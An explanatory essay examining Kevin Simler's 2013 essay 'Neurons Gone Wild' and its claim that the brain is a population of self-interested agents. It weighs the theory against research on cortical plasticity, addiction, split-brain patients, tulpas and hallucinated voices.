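# Kevin Simler's "Neurons Gone Wild": the brain as a population of self-interested agents

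## What the essay argues and where it fits in Simler's writing

Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, published *Neurons Gone Wild*, an essay about the brain and the self, on his blog Melting Asphalt on 10 December 2013. The essay starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that the neurons in a brain compete with one another for the energy and chemical signals that keep them alive. Simler argues that a brain made of such cells will easily grow larger agents that pursue their own goals. His examples include hunger, conscience and the self, and he thinks that one brain can grow more than one self.

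Simler says he took degrees in philosophy and computer science at Berkeley in 2004, began a doctorate in computational linguistics at MIT, and left it in 2006 for the software company Palantir, where he spent seven years as an engineer, manager and product designer. He is not a neuroscientist, and the essay contains no experiments of his own. The essay is interesting for how it combines ideas from Dennett, early artificial intelligence and one very odd book about the ancient world.

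### The series on Julian Jaynes

That book is *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) by the psychologist Julian Jaynes, and the essay is the third of four that Simler wrote about it. Jaynes claimed that people in the early Mediterranean civilisations heard their gods as hallucinated voices telling them what to do, and that they lacked modern introspective consciousness until the voices fell silent, between about 1250 and 500 BC. This is possible only if one brain can hold a second intelligence that speaks and decides alongside the self, so Simler had to make such a brain believable before asking readers to take Jaynes's account of the gods seriously.

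Simler had begun developing these ideas in two earlier pieces from October 2013. In *Mr. Jaynes' Wild Ride* he examines the common picture of the mind as a single private space inside the head, where a person does all their thinking, remembering and deciding. He finds this picture broadly accurate, but points out that it is a metaphor somebody had to invent and that it hides how often parts of the mind work independently or in open conflict.

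*Accepting Deviant Minds* is about trances and hallucinated voices. Simler argues that a hallucinated voice corresponds to a real pattern of neurons, shows real intelligence, and can be reasoned with, placated or ignored. He also argues that anyone who dismisses the voice as unreal because it exists only in the mind should dismiss the self for the same reason. This is a fair reply to one bad reason for dismissing voices, but it doesn't show that a voice has as much mental activity behind it as a self does. To show that, Simler needed an account of what voices and selves are.

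### What counts as an agent

Simler answers that both are agents. He defines an agent as "an entity capable of autonomous, intelligent, goal-directed behavior". People, corporations and governments all qualify, and a plant that grows towards the sun does too, to a small extent.

Two qualifications make this less extravagant than it sounds. First, agency comes in degrees, and a child has less of it than a parent who can plan further ahead. Second, agency is something observers ascribe to a system, not a component they could find by examining it closely. They are right to ascribe it when doing so helps them explain what the system does. Seen up close, a plant's stem lengthens according to the concentration of a hormone, auxin, and no goal is visible. From further back, "it grows towards the light" is the better description, and an observer can also use it to predict what will happen if somebody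 turns the pot round.

This relies on what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as though it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. Taking the stance doesn't require a view on whether the system is conscious or has free will. It is justified if it predicts well and other methods would have been slower or worse. Simler applies it to hallucinated voices in *Accepting Deviant Minds*. In *Neurons Gone Wild* he extends it to exorcism, which he describes as therapy in which the healer addresses the ailment as an agent, bargaining with it or giving it orders.

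When Simler calls a neuron an agent, he means only that it is useful to ask what the neuron is trying to get, not that it has an inner life.

### Four levels of agent in one brain

Simler arranges the brain's agents in a pyramid with four levels. He warns that the levels are convenient labels, since agents of every size act at the same time and affect each other. He borrows the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's word for this kind of non-hierarchical arrangement, "heterarchy".

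The lowest-level agents are neurons. Dennett, who credits the idea of the selfish neuron to the computational neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, reasons that a neuron without work stops receiving its chemical signals and eventually dies. A neuron therefore benefits from finding new work, as when cells in the visual cortex of a blindfolded person begin to respond to touch.

Neurons combine into modules, small systems with one narrow job each, such as an edge detector in the visual system. This idea dates back to early artificial intelligence research. In 1959 Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, an architecture made up of independent "demons" with simple tasks, and Marvin Minsky later described the whole mind in *The Society of Mind* as a collection of such parts, which he called agents. Simler adds a metabolic argument that when a module loses its job, its neurons wither, so in a sense the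 module "wants" to keep the job or find another.

Simler places drives, instincts and cravings between the modules and the self, and calls them sub-personal agents. People feel them as pulls in one direction or another. These agents cannot speak, but they influence what a person feels and does, and they can use the person's reasoning to justify what they want. One of his gentler examples is the conscience, which parents and other authorities train throughout a person's life, mostly in childhood, with rewards and especially punishments. Simler compares it to United Nations weapons inspectors inside a sovereign country, since it sits in one person's brain but looks after everybody else's interests.

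At the top is the self, the "I" that each of us takes to be in charge. Simler calls it the dominant agent, then softens this to the nominal leader. He quotes Mike Travers, who compares a person's motives to politicians, each trying to advance a faction, and the self to a prime minister. The prime minister has little power of his own and holds office because he has become the public face of the strongest faction. Simler takes this to mean that the self's work is as much public relations as executive control.

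### The argument as four claims

Simler tells his readers at the outset that he doesn't know how much of the essay is true, only that it is "damn interesting". Finding out means taking the argument apart, because it consists of four claims and any of them could fail without the rest:

1. Neurons compete with one another for energy and chemical signals.
2. Larger systems in the brain inherit agency from the neurons that compose them.
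3. The self is therefore a growth, which forms as a brain deals with its surroundings, and not a fixed part that the genes lay down.
4. Because selves grow, a brain can grow more than one.

Experiments can bear directly on whether neurons compete. It is harder to pin down Simler's claim that drives and selves inherit agency from the selfish neurons below them, getting it "pretty much for free" instead of having to create it "from scratch". He argues that agents grow better in a brain, which already teems with agents, than in a computer, just as bacteria grow better in glucose-rich agar than in saltwater. But this treats agency as a kind of nutrient, which fits poorly with his own definition of it as a description that observers find useful. Observers can't yet infer anything about a module from the usefulness of that description for a neuron. Simler still needs to explain why a group of self-interested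 cells would act together towards any goal.

Simler took up the same difficulty a little over two years later, this time with people instead of neurons. In *Minimum Viable Superorganism* (2016), written for the blog Ribbonfarm, he looks for the minimum needed to make selfish individuals act as one group. A shared interest isn't enough, because a hundred neighbours may all want a fence against wild animals while each prefers that the others build it. A government could punish those who don't help, but it is also a group that has to act as one, so it faces the same problem. A man strong enough to rule alone gains more by robbing his subjects than by leading them.

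Simler's solution is prestige. Members gladly grant status to whoever advances the group's goals, because celebrating such a person is a good way to win a useful friend. Each step therefore benefits the person who takes it. On this basis, he suggests that even groups without leaders or a membership list, such as the "Deep State", could have real agency.

That account requires a reward for every contribution, but *Neurons Gone Wild* doesn't identify what rewards neurons for serving the larger system's goal. The chemical signals in Dennett's explanation are a candidate, since they go to working cells. Simler doesn't make this connection, and somebody would have to show that "working" means doing what the module or drive needs, not just firing along with neighbouring cells.

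Simler's case for the self as a growth begins with a thought experiment about a girl who grows up from infancy without socialising contact. He supposes she would recognise herself in a mirror. But without language, norms or shame, the agent at the top of her brain would have no public role, and she would be an intelligent creature without a persona.

*Personhood* (2014) describes how the growing happens. Simler uses "person" there to mean someone who keeps up one side of a social bargain by having a name and a face, standing by promises, giving reasons when asked and feeling shame at the right moments. Personhood, like agency, is a matter of degree, and nobody has to teach it outright. Other people deal smoothly with a child who behaves like a person and make life harder for one who doesn't, and a brain that learns from reward will pick up the difference. In *The Essence of Peopling*, Perry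 pairs Simler's remark that people "infect" each other with personhood with developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat's view that children become aware of themselves because others are aware of them.

This explanation is more convincing than the one about fertile soil. It requires only a brain that learns from reward, so the self could be a growth even if Dennett is wrong that neurons are selfish.

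Simler uses embryos to explain how a brain could have more than one self. An embryo can grow heads and limbs in various places, and only careful regulation of its early cells keeps the usual number. When that regulation fails, a snake can hatch with two heads. Simler believes that selves can have similar "birth defects", and his possible cases include hallucinated voices and tulpas, the imagined companions that some people deliberately cultivate. The comparison makes it plausible that a brain could grow more than one self, but it doesn't explain what regulates that growth.

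*Personhood* suggests an answer, although Simler doesn't state it. If people reward one another for being a single consistent agent, and lose patience with anyone who keeps contradicting himself, social pressure would tend to limit each person to one self. People might develop a second self in a society that welcomed one.

That is close to what Simler thinks happened in Jaynes's ancient cities. *Hallucinated Gods*, which closed the series in January 2014, describes how a child in such a society would have learned to hear a god. The child would have internalised the orders of parents and priests, with the help of temples and statues, and learned from other people which god the voice belonged to. Simler places these gods at roughly the level of the self. They could draw on language and reasoning directly, unlike the rogue networks in a typical modern brain, which sit lower down.

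Simler ends up believing that Jaynes is "more right than wrong". But he admits that he picked material that favors the theory, that he has seen good but not extraordinary evidence for it, and that he can hardly believe ancient people weren't conscious. The argument about neurons adds little to that evidence. At best it makes it credible that a brain could host a god, whereas Jaynes claims that the typical brain hosted one for thousands of years.

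### The self as a spokesman

Simler's later writing says less about the many agents inside the brain and more about the prime minister's job of speaking for others. In *Personhood*, he writes that society runs on reasons as a sort of currency. People are always asking each other to explain their actions, which gives everyone a strong incentive to produce "counterfeit reasons", his name for pretexts and rationalisations that pass for real reasons. He says personhood is also always a fiction, "the fiction of being a consistent, singular agent", and that addicts have trouble because they can't keep it up as convincingly as the rest of us.

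*Crony Beliefs* (2016) extends the idea from reasons to beliefs. Simler imagines a property firm in a corrupt town that hires the mayor's nephew. The nephew is terrible at his job, but he is worth his salary because the mayor now leaves the firm alone. Simler argues that brains similarly adopt some beliefs for the impression they make on other people, then protect them from criticism much as the firm protects the nephew. Signs of such a belief include anger when it is challenged and reluctance to bet on it. The belief may also be true and useful. Simler also traces all our biggest thinking errors to social incentives, though he says he doesn't have much confidence in this claim.

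The fullest version is *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Simler wrote with the economist Robin Hanson. They argue that people are very often unaware of their real reasons for acting, and that this ignorance is useful because people get along more easily in a social group when they don't know their own selfish motives. Much of the book describes cases where behaviour fits the stated motive badly. For example, donors say they give in order to help, but few check whether a charity achieves much with the money, which makes more sense if they want to look generous than if they want to help. Some reviewers were critical. John Lanchester thought Simler and Hanson took a worthwhile argument too far, and Park MacDougald objected to how much they rely on social psychology, a field in the middle of a replication crisis.

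If the self is a spokesman, people's explanations of their own behavior are less reliable than they seem. When a woman explains why she walked out of a meeting, her listeners usually assume that only she knows the cause. On Simler's view, the explanation comes from an agent whose job is to sound reasonable and which may never have learned the cause. He mentions an experiment on a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer share information. The experimenters showed the right hemisphere a command to get up and walk to the door, and the left hemisphere, which controls speech, made up an errand to explain the walk. A sincere explanation can therefore be false, and someone who watches what a person does may understand her motives better than she does.

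This also weakens some of Simler's own evidence. In *Neurons Gone Wild* he says that people can reason about sub-personal agents without neuroscience because they can feel them through introspection. But if people are bad at identifying their own motives, they may be no better at telling how many agents share their brain. A man who blames his smoking on an inner addict could be giving another counterfeit reason, one that conveniently shifts the blame away from himself.

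Simler's later work is less exposed to this problem, partly because it assumes much less. *Crony Beliefs* treats "the brain" as a single agent that weighs social rewards, and a reader could accept all of it without believing that any neuron is selfish. The 2013 essay, by contrast, claims that agency in the brain arises from the bottom up, and that claim depends on whether neurons really do compete.

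## Do neurons compete for work?

Simler found the idea of the selfish neuron in *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, a 2013 interview with Dennett on the website Edge. Dennett asks why neurons that have lost their usual job should be so eager to take on another. Much as an economist might, he answers that an idle neuron stops receiving neuromodulators, chemical signals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how readily cells respond. Its receptors for them then start to disappear, which makes it even harder for the neuron to find work, until it dies. If this is right, a brain can reorganize itself after an injury without anything directing the process.

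For most of his career, Dennett thought of neurons as simple workers that a machine could replace. In the 1970s he explained intelligence by breaking the mind into a committee of specialists, then breaking each specialist into simpler ones until he reached workers of this kind. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, says he stopped at least one step too early. He contrasts neurons with the parts of a computer, which get electricity whether or not they do anything useful and so have nothing to gain by being enterprising. He now thought that a neuron has to earn its energy and raw materials in a marketplace.

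In 2008 he added that neurons are still "good team players". They compete to stay active and influential, but unlike cancer cells they don't try to multiply. By 2013 he went further, suggesting that some genetic switch makes neurons slightly feral, so that they recover talents their single-celled ancestors needed to live alone. A Gizmodo article about the interview quotes him comparing the brain to an anarchy with some democracy in it, which achieves a well-organized mind when all goes well.

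A reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2013) objects that the idea of a feral neuron confuses a neuron's work of feeding and maintaining itself as a cell with its work of sending signals. A cell that went feral would do more of the first, and the result would be a tumour rather than a livelier mind. The reply adds that neurons could hardly live independently, since they rely on glia, the cells that surround and nourish them. This second point seems weaker to me than it looks, because most human workers couldn't feed themselves without an economy either, and that is why they need a job.

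The first objection is harder to answer, because Dennett's argument requires that a cell get more of what it lives on when it signals well. The brain's blood supply works a little like this. Antikythera's *Block Diagram* describes how capillaries widen and narrow from second to second, each feeding less than a cubic millimetre of tissue. But even a tenth of a cubic millimetre can hold thousands of neurons, so a cell that does little still gets fed if its neighbours are active, which is the same problem Simler's villagers had with their fence.

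Dennett returned to the idea in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where the mindless workers are no longer neurons but the proteins and other small parts inside them. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, see a problem with this move. A psychologist who breaks memory into parts gets things like encoders and retrievers, each defined by what it does for remembering. Someone who starts from neurons with their own interests gets groups defined by what matters to those neurons, and the two lists of parts may never match. This is awkward for Simler, who wants drives and selves to inherit their agency from neurons, because a neuron's goals could have nothing to do with food or with right and wrong.

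### The joined fingers and the blindfolds

Dennett cites two experiments as evidence, and Simler repeats both. In the first, as Dennett tells it, the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sutured two of a monkey's fingers together. The monkey then needed less cortex for them, so the regions for those fingers shrank, freeing cortex for other uses. Soon after the sutures came out, the regions returned to about their old size.

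The published experiment is a bit different. Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues (1988), in *Cortical Representational Plasticity*, describe joining an adult owl monkey's third and fourth fingers for seven months, then using fine electrodes to map area 3b, a region of cortex that responds to touch. This region normally has a sharp border between the zones for neighbouring fingers, with neurons on each side responding to only one finger. In this monkey the border had gone, and neurons across a broad strip responded to both fingers. In a fuller report, Allard and colleagues (1991) mapped the cortex 3 to 7.5 months after the operation and found that it represented the joined fingers much like a single normal one.

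So the researchers found a merger, whereas Dennett describes shrinkage. At the end, they separated the fingers and immediately recorded again. Nearly all the neurons they tested in the strip still responded to both fingers. The map may well recover over the following weeks, but these recordings don't show that.

The bigger problem is that unemployment doesn't explain the result, because no neuron in this experiment lost its job. Both fingers kept sending signals, but the timing changed because joined fingers tend to touch things at the same moment. The researchers wanted to know whether neurons come to respond to inputs that arrive together, and found that they do.

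Merzenich's review includes operations that fit Dennett's view better. When experimenters cut a single skin nerve in a monkey, the silenced patch of cortex started responding to neighbouring skin almost at once, and the takeover was usually complete within a few days. But when they amputated two fingers, no patch of skin shifted its place on the map by more than about 0.7 millimetres, so the takeover was always incomplete and some neurons were left without work, even if they needed it.

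Merzenich and colleagues attribute this limit to wiring. Each touch input reaches more of the cortex than it normally activates, and reorganization probably strengthens existing connections. In cats, a drug that blocks inhibition made the patch of skin each neuron responds to about eight times larger on average, so the extra connections must already have been in place.

Dennett's description of the blindfold experiment is more accurate, except that he says it lasted eight weeks. Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, blindfolded sighted adults for five days. Alvaro Pascual-Leone, whom Dennett credits with the work, was on the team. Of the 47 volunteers, 32 had brain scans and 15 took a separate test with magnetic stimulation. In both experiments, the researchers chose at random who wore the blindfold all week. Everyone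 studied Braille for four to six hours a day and played touch games for another two.

On the first and third days, the visual cortex's response to touch did not differ significantly between the groups. On the fifth day, the response was stronger in the blindfolded group. A day after the blindfolds came off, the difference had disappeared.

To test whether this activity was useful, the researchers disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses on the fifth day. The blindfolded volunteers' errors in telling Braille characters apart rose from about 21% to 29%, while the pulses had no significant effect on the other volunteers. A day after the blindfolds came off, the pulses no longer affected the blindfolded group either, although those volunteers had kept their new skill. Dennett is therefore right that neurons in the visual cortex can take on useful work in touch.

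It is much less likely that the neurons did so to save their lives. Merabet and colleagues think five days is too short for new long-range connections to grow, and suggest that the blindfold unmasked existing ones. They also mention a later study in which primary visual cortex responded during a difficult touch task after only 40 to 60 minutes of blindfolding, which is less time than people spend with their eyes shut every night. It is also not clear that the visual cortex was idle, since most of the blindfolded volunteers began to have vivid visual hallucinations of people and objects within the first two days.

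Dennett could reply that neurons look for work well before they starve, just as people eat long before they are in danger. That would fit the timing, but it would also make it very hard to test whether the threat of death drives neurons with experiments like these, which measured what neurons responded to and not whether their supplies were running low.

### Does the cortex really change jobs?

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer think researchers have misread this whole body of work. Their *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023) re-examines ten classic studies in which a brain region seemed to take on a new function. A summary from their side, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), says they accept that brains adapt but deny that a region takes up a function unrelated to its old one. They argue that the region instead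 makes more use of abilities it has had since birth.

Merabet's unmasking and Merzenich's pre-existing connections both fit this view quite well. In Dennett's terms, the neuron already had a second job and now does more of it, rather than retraining for a new one.

Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues published a more direct test in 2025. Earlier studies had mostly compared amputees with other people, years after the operation. Schone's team scanned three adults before a planned arm amputation and followed them for up to five years afterwards. Dennett's account suggests that the neurons for the missing hand should look for work nearby, for instance with the lips, whose brain region is close to the hand's. The team found no sign that the lip region had expanded into the hand region. The brain's map of the hand was still there, and a program trained on scans from before the surgery could identify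 which missing finger a person was trying to move.

Only three people were studied, but each served as their own comparison, so differences between people can't easily explain the result. It doesn't contradict the monkey experiments, where inputs moved a millimetre or two at most in area 3b, but it counts against the idea that idle neurons take whatever work they can find. A defender of that idea could reply that the hand neurons weren't idle, because the patients could still try to move their fingers. That may be true, but if losing an entire arm doesn't make those neurons idle, it is hard to say what would.

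### Competition in the developing brain

Some neurons do die for lack of work, mostly early in life. A developing nervous system makes more neurons than it keeps, and in many groups about half die. Each neuron sends a fibre towards a target, such as a muscle or gland, which releases a small amount of a protein called a growth factor. Neurons that get too little of it destroy themselves through a built-in programme.

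Rita Levi-Montalcini and Stanley Cohen identified the first of these proteins, nerve growth factor, in the 1950s. The evidence is clearest for certain neurons outside the brain. In a young animal, extra growth factor keeps more of these neurons alive, and antibodies against it kill most of them. The competition helps the animal by matching the number of neurons to the size of the target.

This closely resembles Dennett's account, but the neurons compete at a different age and for a different resource. Adult neurons generally depend much less on growth factors to stay alive, and most of them last for decades. Evidence that young neurons compete to survive therefore doesn't show that adult ones do.

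The early death of neurons might still explain where selfish adult neurons come from. In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter speculates that early death could act as a filter, leaving adults with the neurons that were best at securing their own survival. The commenter doubts that neurons vary enough for this to matter much. Another difficulty is that surviving neurons don't reproduce. Natural selection shaped bacteria over billions of generations, whereas a brain's neurons go through something more like a single round of selection.

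### Paying neurons to be useful

Suppose that adult neurons do compete. They might still compete for the wrong thing unless something rewards them for serving the larger system, which is the gap in Simler's account. Balduzzi (2014), in *Cortical prediction markets*, offers a mathematical answer. His model neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight that represents the strength of the connection, and fires if the total is above a threshold. It adjusts its weights to make this score as high as possible:

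score = expected value of [utility × (total input − threshold), counted only when the neuron fires] − cost of its connections

The utility measures how well things turned out when the neuron fired, and a chemical such as dopamine could carry that information. The cost represents the resources that strong connections use.

An invented example shows why the utility matters so much. A neuron can have only one input connection, with a weight of 1, and its threshold is 0, so it earns exactly the utility each time it fires. It can take input from a cell that detects flicker, which is active in 60 of every 100 moments, or from one that detects movement, which is active in 20. Either connection subtracts 10 from its earnings per 100 moments. Other neurons gain 3 each time this one signals movement and lose 1 each time it signals flicker, which only distracts them.

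| Utility of each firing | Score for flicker | Score for movement | Neuron's choice | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Flicker | −60 |
| Its value to other neurons | −60 − 10 = −70 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Movement | +60 |

The neuron is equally selfish in both cases and ends up with 50 in each, but only the second way of rewarding it benefits the rest of the brain. Balduzzi includes the first kind of reward, a constant utility of 1, among his examples and says that it encourages neurons to fire for frequent inputs.

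For the second, a neuron needs to estimate how useful its firing is to other neurons. Balduzzi measures this usefulness by adding up the weights that other neurons give to its signals, counting only those neurons that fire when it does. The neuron has no access to those weights, so it uses the signals that come back to it as an estimate. In a simulation, he had a network track a target moving along the edge of its visual field, and rewarded only the output layer directly. When the other layers could learn from feedback too, accuracy rose only from 95% to 98%, but the number of correct responses per thousand time steps rose from 243 to 672.

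This is good evidence that self-interested units can cooperate without a manager, at least in a small network with an easy task. Balduzzi presents it as a proof of principle and hopes to extend it to more realistic neurons. His neurons also cooperate without Dennett's threat of death. They are penalized for their connections, but no neuron dies if its reward is too low.

### Load-balancing without goals

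Balduzzi got this result from a standard rule for how connections strengthen when one neuron fires shortly before another, without giving his neurons a new motive. He showed that a neuron following a simplified version of the rule is in effect maximizing a reward, so the same equations can describe the cell either as wanting something or as blindly following a rule.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks the blind rule is enough. Dennett's examples look to him like load-balancing, in which a system spreads work evenly across its parts. He compares them to a red-black tree, a structure programmers use to keep data in order. The program enforces only a few local rules, none of them about the length of a branch, but the tree seems to aim for balance when one branch gets much longer than another.

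Another commenter replies, in the spirit of the intentional stance, that many complicated systems, especially living ones, are easier to predict from what they "want" than from their mechanics, and that Dennett's argument requires only this. A third points out that bacteria can tell nutrients apart and eat the better ones first. If that counts as pursuing a goal, it seems odd to deny that a neuron, which is far more complicated, can pursue one too.

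The reply succeeds in principle under Simler's definition of an agent. But describing neurons as agents must also yield good predictions, and it doesn't in the case of the joined fingers. If neurons compete for jobs, we would expect roughly the shrinking regions and freed cortex that we see. The merger that Merzenich found follows from the simpler rule that neurons come to respond to inputs that arrive together.

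Selfishness would make a difference if a neuron sometimes benefited itself in ways that left the brain worse off, as the one listening to flicker does. A selfish neuron with badly designed rewards would do this regularly, but load-balancing gives no reason to expect it. Neither of Dennett's examples contains such a case, as the sceptics on LessWrong noticed.

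## Cravings, voices and second selves in one brain

Addiction comes closer than either of Dennett's examples to one part of the brain gaining at the expense of the whole. Many smokers sincerely want to quit but keep smoking. Simler thinks the simplest explanation is that a second agent, an "inner addict", shares the smoker's brain and wants something different.

In Simler's account, the first cigarettes flood the brain with neurotransmitters, and a small, weak agent forms around that source of pleasure. The agent grows with each further cigarette, bringing more neurons and modules under its influence, and they come to crave larger doses. Eventually it can use the smoker's own planning and reasoning to get more nicotine. Simler thinks this kind of growth is normally useful, because agents that form around food and sex help a person survive and reproduce. It becomes harmful when people can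 buy pleasures much stronger than any their ancestors encountered.

Simler's evidence comes from the radio programme *This American Life*, whose producers asked people to personify their addictions. One person had already named the voice Stan, "the guy who tells me to smoke". Someone who overslept described haggling with a voice over whether a skirt needed ironing. Simler says that nobody literally hears these voices. The answers show that people find it natural to describe a craving as an agent, though personifications were to be expected because the producers had asked for them. Simler also believes that a particular "cabal" of neurons and modules makes up the addict, but the answers can't show that.

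### One chooser who changes sides

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains the same conflict with much less machinery. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he argues that people and animals discount future rewards along a curve that is very steep close to the reward and much flatter further away:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the chooser is. Suppose k is 1 per day, and the chooser can have either 50 units of reward in 5 days or 100 units in 10 days.

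| Day of choice | Value of 50 units, due on day 5 | Value of 100 units, due on day 10 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 6 = 8.3 | 100 / 11 = 9.1 | 100 units |
| 1 | 50 / 5 = 10 | 100 / 10 = 10 | None |
| 5 | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 6 = 16.7 | 50 units |

The person first wants the larger reward, wavers after a day, and by day 5 strongly prefers the smaller one. Only the time left until each reward has changed. Someone who discounted by a fixed 10% a day would never switch, because the larger reward would be worth more on both day 0 (34.9 against 29.5) and day 5 (59 against 50).

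Ainslie describes competing parties, which he calls interests. An interest is roughly the set of plans and habits that a particular reward keeps going. Interests can act strategically against each other because they are in charge at different times. A smoker who gives her cigarettes away in the morning is protecting her long-term interest from the one that will be stronger by evening. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait a few seconds for more, and most pecked. When they could remove the temptation by pecking another key beforehand, three of the ten birds learned to do so consistently.

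So the conflict by itself isn't evidence of a second agent, because a single chooser whose choices follow one formula also has it, even if that chooser is a pigeon. The formula doesn't explain why a craving gets stronger with use. Simler's idea of a growing agent does, but ordinary learning and withdrawal could explain it too, by making each cigarette more rewarding or each hour without one more unpleasant.

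A second agent would be more useful for explaining a smoker who schemes to get a cigarette while wanting to stop. In *The Active Self* (2024, later revised), the physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes a man who is trying to quit but remembers a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He empties the bag, takes the cigarette and puts everything else back. Byrnes thinks the idea of the cigarette was attractive enough to set off the man's usual ability to plan, without a second planner. The man would have found the thought of himself smoking again unpleasant, but it never came up.

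Byrnes can also explain why the craving feels foreign. The man thinks a lot about how not to smoke, so his brain treats quitting as what *he* wants and the craving as something that happens to him. This seems to me a better explanation of the interviews than Simler's, because it predicts that people will disown and personify the desires they are planning against. Few people personify a desire they aren't resisting, such as wanting lunch.

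### From two heads to two selves

Simler compares a second self to the second head of a two-headed snake. By this analogy, a second self would be another product of the process that made the first, rather than a broken piece of the first.

The analogy is incomplete because a two-headed snake has two brains, which can pull in different directions at the same moment, while two selves in one skull have to share a brain. How much of that brain each self has to itself matters a great deal, but Simler says only that each kind of second agent has its own "wiring diagram" and takes over speech, reasoning and the body in its own way.

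Hallucinated voices can be helpful as well as cruel, and Simler mentions Joan of Arc, who credited hers with whatever good she had done. He is less confident about dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder. He doubts that it involves wholly separate agents and thinks its personalities are probably states of one agent that don't share memories. He also accepts that therapists may sometimes induce them. Phelps goes further and argues that social rewards probably control the behaviour that gets this diagnosis, which would fit Simler's view of how people learn to be one person.

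Simler's account of possession draws on the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who wrote that the gods in trance cultures act like children and must be told what to do. Johnstone saw something similar in acting students who wore masks and felt the mask take over. Many had to learn to speak again, starting with gibberish, which sounds to Simler like a new agent in training. But Johnstone also noticed that people in possession cults don't seem to need speech lessons, though a new agent should need them there too. Byrnes suggests that the students' trances were fragile, and that they avoided speaking because it is normally deliberate and would have ended the trance.

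### Cutting a brain in two

Split-brain patients are the only people on Simler's list whose brains have been physically divided. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Simler writes that each hemisphere then becomes a distinct agent. In experiments, patients could name an object only if it appeared on the right, because the left hemisphere sees that side and controls speech. They could respond to objects on the left only with the left hand.

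Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) found something different in two patients. They showed shapes to the left or right of where each patient was looking, and asked the patients to answer aloud or with either hand. The patients could say whether a shape had appeared, and where, whichever side it was on and however they answered. Yet they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided what the patients saw without creating two conscious agents.

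Tests of two patients years after surgery can't settle whether the hemispheres are one agent or two. Critics replied that one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other, for instance by noticing a small eye or face movement, and that some information can travel by routes below the cortex, so two agents could look like one.

Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025) looked at brain activity instead, and found that about a centimetre of surviving fibres at the back of the corpus callosum was enough to keep the hemispheres working together much as usual, whereas a complete cut badly disrupted this. If it takes an almost total cut to separate the hemispheres, split-brain patients tell us little about how a second self, such as a tulpa, could grow in a brain whose connections are all intact.

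### Learning to hear someone else

The internet community that cultivates tulpas impressed Simler because its methods resemble his account of addiction. Members spend about 100 hours imagining and talking to a companion, the tulpa, before it seems to act on its own. They get rid of one by ignoring it until it fades. Simler says he can't tell whether tulpas are real, and he describes creating one as training "a new brain habit", a much weaker claim than creating a second self.

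Estimates of how many hours of practice it takes to create a tulpa are unreliable. Davies (2022), in *Explaining the Illusion of Independent Agency in Imagined Persons*, cites a guidebook that estimates 200 to 500 hours, and points out that people who fail probably don't post about it. Some tulpas reportedly appear without practice.

People in other cultures also have experiences similar to tulpas. In *Learning to discern the voices of gods, spirits, tulpas and the dead*, Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues compared five communities whose members expect to hear from invisible beings: mediums, tulpamancers, traditional priests in Ghana, charismatic Christians and Western ayahuasca drinkers in Peru. Eleven scholars, who had already interviewed members of at least one of these groups, met eight times over about a year to compare what they knew.

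They found that people train in two main ways, either by paying close attention to their inner experience or by talking to the being as though it were already there. Tulpamancers used to spend hours visualising details such as their companion's ears, but many now just tell it about their day. Each community also teaches newcomers how to recognise a message, and the signs are much the same everywhere. The thought comes suddenly, feels strong or vivid, and doesn't seem to be one's own.

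Luhrmann and colleagues point out that ordinary thoughts can have these qualities too, since some are louder or more sudden than others. A newcomer who learns to attribute those thoughts to a god could begin to hear from the god without any new agent forming. But members say practice changes the experience itself and makes the messages clearer, so the training may do more than teach them to relabel thoughts.

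The comparison can't show how much more, because it had no control group and didn't follow newcomers through their training. Asking people about voices is also hard. Some who hear a voice with their ears say it isn't audible, because they think the question is whether everyone in the room could hear it. Others say it is audible because they believe the spirit is real. Careful follow-up questions can clear up some of this, and the answers persuaded the scholars that many of these people do have the experiences they report. But even an accurate report describes only how things seem. A woman who says that someone else is speaking in her head knows best how that feels, but she has no special knowledge of what produces the feeling.

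### Why voices seem like people

A week before Simler's essay appeared, Bell (2013) made a similar point about hallucinated voices in *A Community of One*. He argued that people who hear voices experience social identities as much as words, and that theories of hallucination had mostly ignored how people acquire these "internalised social actors".

Later interviews support his description. For *Voice-Hearing and Personification* (2020), Alderson-Day, Woods and colleagues interviewed 40 people who had been with early psychosis services for about four months on average. According to *The voice characterisation checklist*, 40% described a voice with several person-like qualities, such as wanting things or being able to make them happen. *Rethinking Social Cognition in Light of Psychosis* describes a psychiatric sample of 199 voice-hearers, 70% of whom had voices resembling people they had met.

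A voice need not have a mind of its own. In *Auditory verbal hallucinations*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2016) argue that speech carries social information, including cues to respond to somebody. It is hard to hear "get out" without also hearing a person who wants you gone. They conclude that ordinary speech processes can account for the social side of voices without a separate social system in the brain. If they are right, a few hallucinated words could seem to come from a whole person.

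### Exorcism and talking back

Simler reads exorcism as therapy that addresses the ailment directly. He thinks it can work if the exorcist has high enough status, perhaps because the self gains a powerful ally. He guesses that curing one case in ten might be enough to keep the practice going.

AVATAR therapy, a modern treatment, does something quite similar. The patient designs a face and voice for the hallucination on a computer, and the therapist speaks as that character. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* describes how the patient practises standing up to the avatar, which later backs down.

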